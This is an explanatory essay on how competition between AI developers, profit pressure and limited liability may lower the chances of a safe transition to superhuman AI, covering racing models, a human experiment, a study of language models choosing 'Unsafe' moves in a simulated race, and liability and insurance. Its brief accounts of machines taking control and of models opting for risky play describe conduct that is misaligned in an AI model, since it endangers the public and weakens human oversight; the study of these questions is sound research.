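# Social and economic systems that may make a friendly singularity less likely, and who is responsible for them

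## What a friendly singularity is, and how institutions could lower its chances

A friendly singularity is a hypothetical transition to artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people, after which humanity is safe and better off. The singularity is the period in which AI improves itself, or designs its successors, so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer the result. Most writing on how to make this transition go well is about how to engineer a machine whose goals do not clash with human ones. Less has been written about the society that builds the machine. Competition between companies, the need to earn a return for investors and weak public supervision may all make a good outcome less likely. If they do, some people may have a duty to change them.

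### Where the terms come from

The statistician I. J. Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine. Later writers far more often quote another passage, which the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gives at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In it, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

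Vinge gave the event its popular name, the singularity. He used it to mean the point at which the arrival of minds greater than human forces people to throw away their old models of the world. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) notes that writers use the word both loosely, for fast technological change with unpredictable consequences, and very strictly, for speed and intelligence going to infinity. He uses it in a moderate sense, for Good's intelligence explosion. He argues in steps that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, soon after that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and soon after that AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent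 systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The mechanism behind the later steps is now called recursive self-improvement, the repeated use of AI systems to build more capable ones. It is "full" when people no longer take part.

The term "friendly" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which uses "Friendly AI" to mean the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. This definition covers behaviour and leaves the inner design open. Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information, since it would fail once the AI outgrew those limits. His later chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), describes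 the greatest danger as people believing they already understand AI. It also contains the much-quoted remark that an AI need not hate people to destroy them, because it could have other uses for their atoms.

For a singularity to be friendly, any solution must make most or nearly all powerful AI systems safe, because the unsafe ones can still do the damage. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy (2015) call this a frequently forgotten point in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, their survey of the early literature. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) adds in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a perfectly obedient system could do enormous harm in the service of a dictator or a doomsday cult. It therefore matters who builds the systems, under what rules and for whom, even if the engineers succeed.

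### How much AI research AI now does

Recursive self-improvement is partly under way. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that "people still set our research priorities". By both companies' accounts, people still take part and full recursive self-improvement has not arrived. Nearly all these figures come from the developers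 themselves. In an outside test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had first worked on those questions rejected both results.

### The claim about institutions

Stated exactly, the claim is this: holding technical knowledge fixed, a safe outcome is less probable under some institutions than under others. Write *F* for a friendly outcome, *S* for the arrival of a singularity, *K* for what engineers know at the time, and *I₁* and *I₂* for two sets of institutions that a real society might have. Then, for some such pair,

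P(*F* | *S*, *K*, *I₁*) < P(*F* | *S*, *K*, *I₂*).

Fixing *K* separates the effect of institutions from the effect of better science. Imagine two countries whose engineers know the same safety tests. In one of them a developer that stops for a month to run the tests loses its customers to a rival; in the other the law obliges every developer to run them. The knowledge is the same and the odds may not be. (Institutions also pay for research and so change *K* over time. That is a further effect, on top of the one in the formula.)

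The claim that institutions could lower the chances of a friendly singularity does not imply that a singularity is certain, or that present institutions make disaster certain, though people often confuse it with these predictions. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a singularity is 10%, and the chance that it turns out well is 60% under one set of institutions and 80% under another. A singularity is unlikely, and a good one is more likely than a bad one even under the worse institutions. The choice of institutions still changes the overall risk of a bad singularity by two percentage points (0.1 × 0.2), which is a great deal if a bad one means extinction.

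The calculation assumes that institutions don't change the 10%, but they may well do so. Heavy investment could bring a singularity nearer, and an effective ban would prevent any singularity, including a friendly one, which is why the formula compares outcomes *given* that a singularity happens. Anyone who shares Good's belief that survival depends on building the machine early will count a long delay as a loss, and will want to know how an institution affects the date as well as the odds.

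The claim assumes that safety takes effort and that care can improve the outcome. If safety were so easy that even a careless developer achieved it, or so hard that no amount of care could help (short of not building the machine at all), institutions would make no difference. The Singularity Institute, which published Yudkowsky's 2001 work, took the same position about its own efforts, writing that if the outcome were predetermined, "there would be no point in trying to intervene".

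Institutions could matter because of externalities, which are costs or benefits of an action that fall on people other than the one who decides on it. A household that burns wood keeps the warmth, but the neighbours get some of the smoke. Similarly, a developer that skips a safety test keeps all of the time saved but bears only a small part of a catastrophe. Nielsen more generally treats safety as something that institutions can supply too much or too little of, and argues that the market will not supply, or will even oppose, some kinds of safety. He expects someone to find cheap recipes for mass destruction if discovery continues under "our existing institutions of technocratic capitalism".

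A collective action problem is a situation in which each party does best by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. For example, parents may drive their children to school because traffic makes walking dangerous, though their own cars are part of that traffic. If just one parent switched to walking, she would only be exposing her own child to the danger. Vinge saw a similar problem in AI. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. Formal models of races between developers make this kind of reasoning precise. Chalmers heard a military version of the argument at West Point, the US Army's academy, when he discussed with cadets and staff whether their government might block this kind of research. The consensus was that it would not, because holding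 back would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

### An old question

These concerns predate chatbots by decades. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would at some stage take control, and notes that I. J. Good was writing by 1959 about the need for machines with human-friendly goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey sorts proposals for how society could respond into five groups: do nothing, integrate the machines into law and the economy, regulate research, merge people with machines, or give up the research. The proposals for regulation include a US board with the power to forbid dangerous projects and an international treaty obliging states to restrict research once a body of experts judged the concern reasonable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had suggested a looser approach,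 fostering good values in society at large so that the machines it produced would share them.

The two authors were skeptical of any plan that relied on society alone. Some machines might never adopt cooperative values, whatever their surroundings, and enforcing rules against those machines would itself require safe and powerful machines. They still counted regulation among the most promising measures for the medium term. Their position is compatible with the claim that institutions can lower the chances of a friendly singularity at a given level of knowledge, since that claim doesn't imply that good institutions can replace knowledge. But their position does limit how much anyone should expect from political reform if the engineering goes badly.

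### If progress is slow

Some of the confident forecasts have proved wrong. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build his machine within the twentieth century. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013), replying to him, stressed that even on Chalmers's argument superintelligence is "not quite inevitable". A sceptical account of one of Chalmers's talks, published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, made the more basic complaint that he had not defined AI, let alone its higher grades.

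In the written version Chalmers does define them, and he also shows how to do without a general notion of intelligence. The argument requires only some capacity, such as programming skill, that grows each time it is used to build the next system, and a link between that capacity and the ones people care about. Either part could fail. Programming skill might grow explosively without improving much else. Or returns might diminish. If a 10% gain makes possible only a further 5%, and that only 2.5%, the total gain levels off at a little over a fifth, however long the process runs. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, since people or the machines might decide not to go on.

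Present-day sceptics make related points. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, says large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, September 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, has reached general intelligence (Expansión, *AGI has arrived*, September 2026). Both may be right without settling the matter, because a system can speed up AI research while falling well short of a human mind in other respects. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), comparing AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to spread over decades because organisations are slow to change how they work.

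If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the problem is much less urgent. Legislators would have time to watch for harm and respond to it, and a mistake by one developer would be less likely to be final. Institutions would still have to deal with ordinary harms from technology, including the inequality and concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves worry about. Slow progress could also still lead to catastrophe. In one of the two routes that Sotala and Yampolskiy describe, people gradually hand over decisions to machines that do the work better, until replacing the machines becomes impractical. A gradual transition would give institutions more time to act but also more to do, because it could produce many competing systems, with the advantage going to those least constrained by respect for human values.

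### From risk to responsibility

Even if an existing system, such as racing, does lower the chances of a friendly singularity, it does not follow that people are responsible for it just because they live and work within it. A schoolchild in Malawi lives in the same world economy as engineers in San Francisco, but nobody would hold her responsible for a system that raises the risk whether or not she has heard of it.

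Part of the trouble is that "responsible" has more than one meaning. When people say that a storm was responsible for a flood, they mean only that the storm caused it. Moral responsibility is different, and it comes in two forms. Backward-looking responsibility is being answerable, and perhaps blameworthy, for something that has happened, as a babysitter is if she leaves the garden gate open and a toddler wanders towards the road. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to help bring something about or prevent it, whether or not one is to blame. A stranger who sees the toddler at the kerb ought to take her hand, even though he didn't leave the gate open.

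To get from "this system raises the risk" to "you are responsible for it" takes at least some of these further premises:

1. Knowledge: you know, or could find out with reasonable effort, that the system has this effect.
2. Ability: you can do something that would help to change the system or weaken its effect, at a cost that others can fairly ask you to bear.
3. Contribution: you have taken part in the system or helped to keep it going.

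Blame for the past normally requires all three, with ability meaning that you could have acted otherwise. A duty for the future seems to require the first two, but whether it also requires the third is open to dispute. The stranger at the kerb suggests that it does not, but his case is unusually easy because he can save the child alone. No single engineer or voter can end a race between companies, and philosophers disagree about whether the duty in such cases falls on individuals or on the groups they belong to.

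One premise can be false while the others are true. A junior employee at an AI company may know a lot and contribute every day but have little power over what the company does. A legislator may have that power but lack the knowledge. Showing that someone isn't responsible also doesn't show that the risk is any lower. A small shareholder may prove that her vote could never have changed company policy, but the policy could still be dangerous.

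Knowing which actions would help may be harder than it looks. Vinge believed that nobody could prevent the singularity but that people were free to set its "initial conditions", much as a small push decides where an avalanche starts, though he admitted that the right push may not be clear. An engineer can be convinced that racing raises the risk and still not know whether resigning, or staying to argue for slower releases, would reduce it.

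## Racing: why competing developers may cut safety

Racing is competition in which finishing first is worth so much that developers give up safety for speed. Competition doesn't always have this effect. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely for passengers, and flying is very safe. Whether AI developers end up racing depends on how close the competitors are, how much each minds losing and how much time safety work takes. Researchers have studied how these factors combine, first with equations and more recently with experiments on people and AI models.

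### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the standard model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a single number for its talent, money and ideas, drawn at random between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Because precautions take time, a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's AI comes into use, so the other teams' precautions make no difference.

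A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Dropping precautions helps a team more when the maximum capability, μ, is low. A team that drops all its precautions adds only one point to its score. If μ is 10, one point rarely changes the result, and the more capable team usually wins. But if μ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats a completely careful one, however capable the careful team is.

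### How much safety a leader can afford

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ. The leader chooses safety *s*. The rival can still win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so it has two options:

1. Stay behind. The leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, and a safe win by the leader is worth 1 − *e* to the rival. The rival can expect (1 − *e*)*s*.
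2. Overtake. The rival wins with a safety level of about *s* − Δ, so it can expect *s* − Δ.

Overtaking pays only if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*. Taking *s* from both sides and rearranging gives *es* > Δ, or *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without giving its rival a reason to overtake, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.8, the leader chooses *s* = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the risk of disaster is 75%. The rival's expected payoff is 0.05 whether it overtakes (0.25 − 0.2) or stays behind (0.2 × 0.25), so it gains nothing by cutting safety further. With the same lead but an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses *s* = 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety.

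Neither team wants the 75% risk. If both took full precautions, the leader would still finish first, because it is more capable. Both teams' expected payoffs would quadruple, the leader's from 0.25 to 1 and the rival's from 0.05 to 0.2. But the rival could then do better still by cutting its safety to just under 0.8 and winning, so the leader can't rely on it to stay careful. This makes the race a collective action problem. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach the bad result gradually, as each repeatedly lowers its safety a little in response to the others.

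They recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) analyse another way to reduce it. Developers would promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If they promise half, and each values the donated money as highly as a win of its own, their effective enmity falls by half. In the example above, it would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and the risk from 75% to 50%. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a developer rich enough to owe the money may also be powerful enough to avoid paying it.

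### More teams and better information

The size of the lead is a matter of luck, so the overall risk is an average over all the leads that might occur. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the average is

1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ),

without the last term if μ is smaller than *e*.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. If no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose the same safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), with 1 as the upper limit. If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability *c* chooses *s*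 = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. The formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Risk rises with the number of teams throughout the table. When all capabilities are public, this is because the best two of five teams are usually closer together than two teams alone. The average lead is μ/(*n* + 1), which falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. However, more teams can lower the risk when μ is high and teams know only their own capability. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only a weak team takes chances and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

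The effect of information is more surprising. It seems natural that competitors who know where they stand would behave more sensibly, but ignorance is always the safest condition in this model. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether a small cut would win it the race, and usually the cut would not. Once two teams know that they are nearly level, each knows that a small cut would be decisive. (Making all capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own, but only if both μ and enmity are low.)

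None of this justifies secrecy, which Armstrong and colleagues point out can hinder the trust that an agreement needs. It may also be too late for secrecy. They thought that AI developers in 2013 were effectively ignorant of their own capability, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now publish test scores with each new model, so rivals have a fair idea of who is ahead, though not of how far anyone is from the finish.

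### Races with many rounds

In the basic model each team chooses its safety once. Real developers make such choices repeatedly and can respond to what their rivals did last time. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model this in *To regulate or not* as a race with a fixed number of rounds, each with a small reward, and a large prize at the end. In each round a team can play safe, which costs money, or unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it forward *v* times as fast. A team that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a disaster in which it loses everything, and a team that is unsafe half the time has half that risk. Others may also find out that a team was unsafe, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

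In this model, some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. Successful strategies spread because teams imitate others that are doing well, rather than calculating the best strategy as they do in the basic model.

Suppose first that the final prize is close and matters far more than the rewards along the way. Two teams finish together and share the prize if both are safe or both are unsafe. Unsafe teams finish *v* times as fast, so they earn *v* times as much per round if they avoid disaster, which they do with probability 1 − *p*. Both teams do better by being safe if 1 > *v*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

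But when teams imitate one another, they come to play safe only at a higher level of risk. A safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe one. Averaged over the two kinds of opponent, unsafe teams therefore earn three times as much of the prize as safe teams, before counting speed and disasters. With those included, safety spreads only if 1 > 3*v*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

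If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger makes teams careful without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, all teams would be better off working safely but they drift towards unsafe work, so regulation helps. Below 33%, Han and colleagues conclude that regulation does harm, because the teams gain more from speed than they lose from disasters. When the finish is very distant, teams can be more careful than is good for them, and heavy monitoring lowers their earnings further.

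Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average payoff of the teams in the race, which limits how far their results can be used to argue against regulation. At a disaster risk of 20%, unsafe teams can expect 1.2 times as much as safe ones (1.5 × 0.8), so recklessness counts as the better outcome. The calculation leaves out people outside the race. If the disaster also fell on them, few would accept a one-in-five chance of it so that AI companies could earn a fifth more. The model is therefore better evidence about when developers would gain from being regulated than about when governments should regulate them. Even judged by developers' gains alone, the case for regulation gets stronger as more teams compete, because the range in which regulation helps grows and the range in which danger alone keeps teams careful disappears.

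All the teams in this race are equally well connected to one another. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption and simulates teams that compete only with their neighbours in a network. This changes little if every team has the same number of neighbours, but if a few teams have many connections and most have few, unsafe play becomes much rarer and less regulation is needed. The researchers suggest that regulators could concentrate on a small number of influential developers. The finding is encouraging, but the simulated populations have at least 100 teams, and only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. In such a small group, nearly everyone competes directly with everyone else, which is closer to the original model.

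### Races between states

Governments may also race, and they know less than companies do about each other's progress. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states competing to put a dangerous new military technology into use, where a disaster would affect all of them. A lead makes a state more likely to win but doesn't guarantee victory, as it does in the basic model. The more decisive the race, the more a small lead raises the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state can then greatly improve its chances by cutting safety slightly.

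In this setting, publishing a rival's progress could calm a race or make it worse. States that learn they are far apart compete less, which lowers the risk, but states that learn they are evenly matched do not. It is hard to know which effect the information will have before publishing it.

A state that is behind in a race may still be cautious. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine when a state would use a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state holds off unless it catches up. A capable lagging state that regards its rival's victory as a calamity may not hold off. The leader may be able to reward restraint by sharing technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, whose title alludes to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager find that a lagging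 state will sometimes agree to give up one dangerous technology if the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal can last without an outside enforcer as long as each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it.

### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race, which equations for rational or imitative players can't show. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each participant representing a company. In every round a participant chose Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and usually paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company further ahead at the end won 100 units of game money, worth £2, and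 tied companies split the prize.

Only players who won or tied faced a risk from choosing Unsafe. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all the money earned in the race, depending on the group. A winner who had done so in half the rounds faced half that risk.

The game has the same trap as the models, even at 90%. If both players choose Safe in every round of a nine-round race, they tie and get 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, she wins by half a step and has only a 10% risk of losing her money, so she can expect about 99 units. But if both choose Unsafe in every round, they tie again and can expect fewer than 7 units each.

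The main analysis covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose it 56% of the time. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not. A group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, so people did respond somewhat to a much lower risk.

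The findings behind the paper's title came from exploratory analyses, which look for patterns after the data are collected. The clearest pattern was that people copied their rivals. In the fullest analysis, the odds that a participant who had just played Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. In the test registered in advance, however, the same effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

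The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step further ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. In a simpler version of the analysis, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because players get ahead by making unsafe moves. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading their results as causal, so "drives" in the title is too strong.

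The experiment also does not show that competition makes people act less safely, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group without one. It does suggest that recklessness can spread from one competitor to another, even among people who don't particularly like risk. If that also holds for companies, a developer that cuts corners endangers people both directly and through the example it sets.

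### Language models in the same race

AI systems now do part of the work of AI development, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, August 2026) tested how seven language models play this game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The share was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for Google's three Gemini models.

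People's choices ranged almost all the way from cautious to reckless, while most of the models each stayed within a narrow range. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so it responded far more strongly to the stated risk than people did. In races between three to five copies of GPT-5-nano, the model chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85% of the time in either position.

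Instructions had a much larger effect. When Pham and colleagues told a model that the executive it represented was willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, its share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In a company that delegates work to such systems, managers' instructions may matter more than the models' own caution.

It is unclear whether the seven models understood the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Qwen was not one of the seven, and larger models may well do better, but a model can give a sensible-looking answer without having followed the race. Several of the seven are small, cheap versions of their makers' models, so the word "frontier" in the title overstates what was tested.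 Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and warn that a Safe choice in the game does not measure how safe a model is in general.

### Do the assumptions fit the AI industry?

Some features of the industry in 2026 match the models well. A few developers compete at the frontier, their leads last only months, and each knows roughly what the others have achieved. In the basic model, close competitors who know they are close face the highest risk. Other features fit less well. Companies can talk to each other and must consider laws and their reputations, and some have paused parts of their work despite having close rivals. The size of the danger depends especially on four assumptions.

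One assumption is that there is a single winner, which is false in today's market. Several companies sell similar models at the same time, and the one that releases its model second still finds customers. That should reduce enmity and therefore the pressure to cut corners. But developers might not expect the present market to last. If full recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, the race to reach it would have a single winner. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han et al., 2021) argues that people who believe a race is happening may feel obliged to cut corners, whether or not the race is real.

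Having several winners adds a risk that the basic model leaves out, because in that model only the first AI can cause a disaster. If five companies release very powerful systems, and each system independently has a 90% chance of being safe, the chance that all five are safe is 59%. Less intense competition could therefore still end badly if it puts a larger number of dangerous systems into use.

Another assumption in the models is that safety slows a developer down. Some precautions do, such as testing a finished AI system for dangerous abilities before release. Other safety work improves the product, since customers want a system that does what they ask and doesn't delete their files. If most safety work also improved the product, racing would do much less harm. In the basic model with two teams, an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, raising μ from 2 to 10, so that cutting corners matters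 less, lowers the risk from 42% to about 10%.

But even a small speed advantage can be enough to make teams cut safety if the winner takes everything. Suppose that unsafe work is only 1% faster in Han and colleagues' model of a race. All teams would then do better by working safely at any disaster risk above 1%, yet they would drift towards unsafe work at any risk below 67%. Reducing the delay from safety work would therefore help only a little, unless the remaining delay were so short that skipping it could no longer decide who finishes first. That would be hard to achieve for the most important tests, because developers can run many of them only when a model is nearly ready.

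The risk also depends on whom a disaster harms. In the basic model it harms everyone equally, so a team that cuts its safety puts itself at risk too. In the two experiments only the reckless winner loses anything. A real catastrophe would probably lie between these cases, with most of the harm falling on people other than those who caused it. Suppose that a disaster harms each team only half as much as in the basic model, because the rest of the harm falls on the public. The leader can then maintain only half as much safety before its rival has reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the risk rises from 50% to 75%, the same as if the enmity had doubled. The basic model may therefore underestimate the risk from companies that expect others to bear the harm from their mistakes. If the disaster is human extinction, the model's assumption of equal harm is about right.

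Finally, the players know the risk, which in the experiment with people was on the screen in every round. AI developers have no such figure, and experts disagree widely about it. Regulators have the same problem, because the advice of Han and colleagues depends on whether the risk is nearer 20% or 50%, and nobody can measure it before the technology exists.

Better estimates might not change behaviour much, since people who faced a 90% risk were no more careful than those who faced 60%. But uncertainty can make a race more dangerous even if developers are right about the risk on average. If ten equally able companies each make an honest but imperfect estimate of the risk, some will overestimate it and others will underestimate it. The company with the lowest estimate will see the least need for precautions, so it will probably finish first.

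## Profit pressure and who controls the companies

Even a developer with no rivals might take more risk than the public would accept, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Competition strengthens the temptation to take such risks.

### What a company can lose

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A company can earn an extra $20 billion by cutting its tests short and releasing a new model several months early. The early release would also raise the probability of a catastrophe costing society $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year, by 0.1 percentage points. The company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth.

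- The company expects to lose 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion. Set against its extra earnings, this leaves it $19 billion better off.
- Society expects to lose 0.001 × $100 trillion = $100 billion. Even if the company's $20 billion counts as a gain to society, society is $80 billion worse off.

A company that considers only its own money would therefore accept any added risk below 2% ($20 billion ÷ $1 trillion). For society the limit is 0.02%, a hundred times lower. The company can exceed society's limit without anyone there being reckless or wrong about the odds. A smaller company worth $50 billion would have even less to lose, since a 0.1% risk would mean an expected loss of only $50 million. A company that will go bankrupt without the release loses nothing by taking the risk.

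The calculation leaves out benefits to other people, which can be very large. The economist William Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that innovators kept only about 2% of the value that their innovations created. If that held here, the $20 billion would come with about $1 trillion of benefits, ten times the expected harm, and society should welcome the release. But an early release mostly gives customers something a few months sooner than they would otherwise have had it. Some of the $20 billion is also probably business taken from rivals, which makes society no richer. The argument that companies take too much risk is therefore stronger for decisions about timing than for the decision to develop a useful technology at all.

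Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks to investors in a prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 contains 69,800 words on risk, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). Chakravorti complains that the prospectus treats harms such as job losses and rogue AI agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. Since a prospectus exists to warn investors, this doesn't show that the company ignores everyone else. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document on the harms to the rest of the public.

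### Liability and insurance

Courts can narrow the gap by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but only up to a point. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, even if the company can't pay its victims. Few people would invest in large companies without this protection, but it also means that once damages exceed everything the company owns, further harm costs the owners nothing.

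In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed how people and firms behave when they are "judgment-proof", meaning that they can't pay the full damages a court might award. They take too little care, because they would never have to pay some of the damages that care would prevent. They also do too much of the dangerous activity, and they have little reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on their victims.

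Evidence from industrial pollution supports Shavell's account. Pat Akey and Ian Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) examines a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies stronger protection against paying their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. The subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5–9%, apparently because the companies invested less in pollution control.

One remedy is compulsory insurance. Insurers have to pay for accidents, so they have a reason to check how careful their clients are, and they can charge careless clients more. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that a Texas insurance requirement for oil and gas producers substantially improved the environmental record of small firms. However, those insurers could learn from many past accidents, and there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. If insurers can't tell careful clients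 from careless ones, insurance may make everyone less careful. The possible losses are also too large to insure. American nuclear operators must provide roughly $16 billion of cover for an accident through insurance and a shared fund, and the catastrophe in the example would cost more than 6,000 times as much.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that courts should add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. This would make developers pay for the risk of disasters that are too large to compensate or that would destroy the courts themselves. Suppose that the early release in the example also has a 20% chance of causing such an accident, and that the company would have to pay $500 billion for it. The expected bill is $100 billion (0.2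 × $500 billion), which equals the expected harm to society, so the company would wait.

If the chance of the smaller accident is only 5%, though, the award would have to be $2 trillion, twice what the company is worth, and the company would again be judgment-proof. Weil would therefore also require developers to carry more insurance for more dangerous systems. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen, and companies would have more reason to hide near misses. Most seriously, the first big accident might be the catastrophe itself. Liability is therefore likely to work much better against moderate harms that developers can already foresee than against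 extinction.

### Impatience and profit

Profit-seeking itself is a different problem from the short-termism that critics of business often blame. Short-termism means giving up a larger profit later for a smaller one now, which harms the company's own shareholders. The early release in the example makes shareholders richer on average but harms other people.

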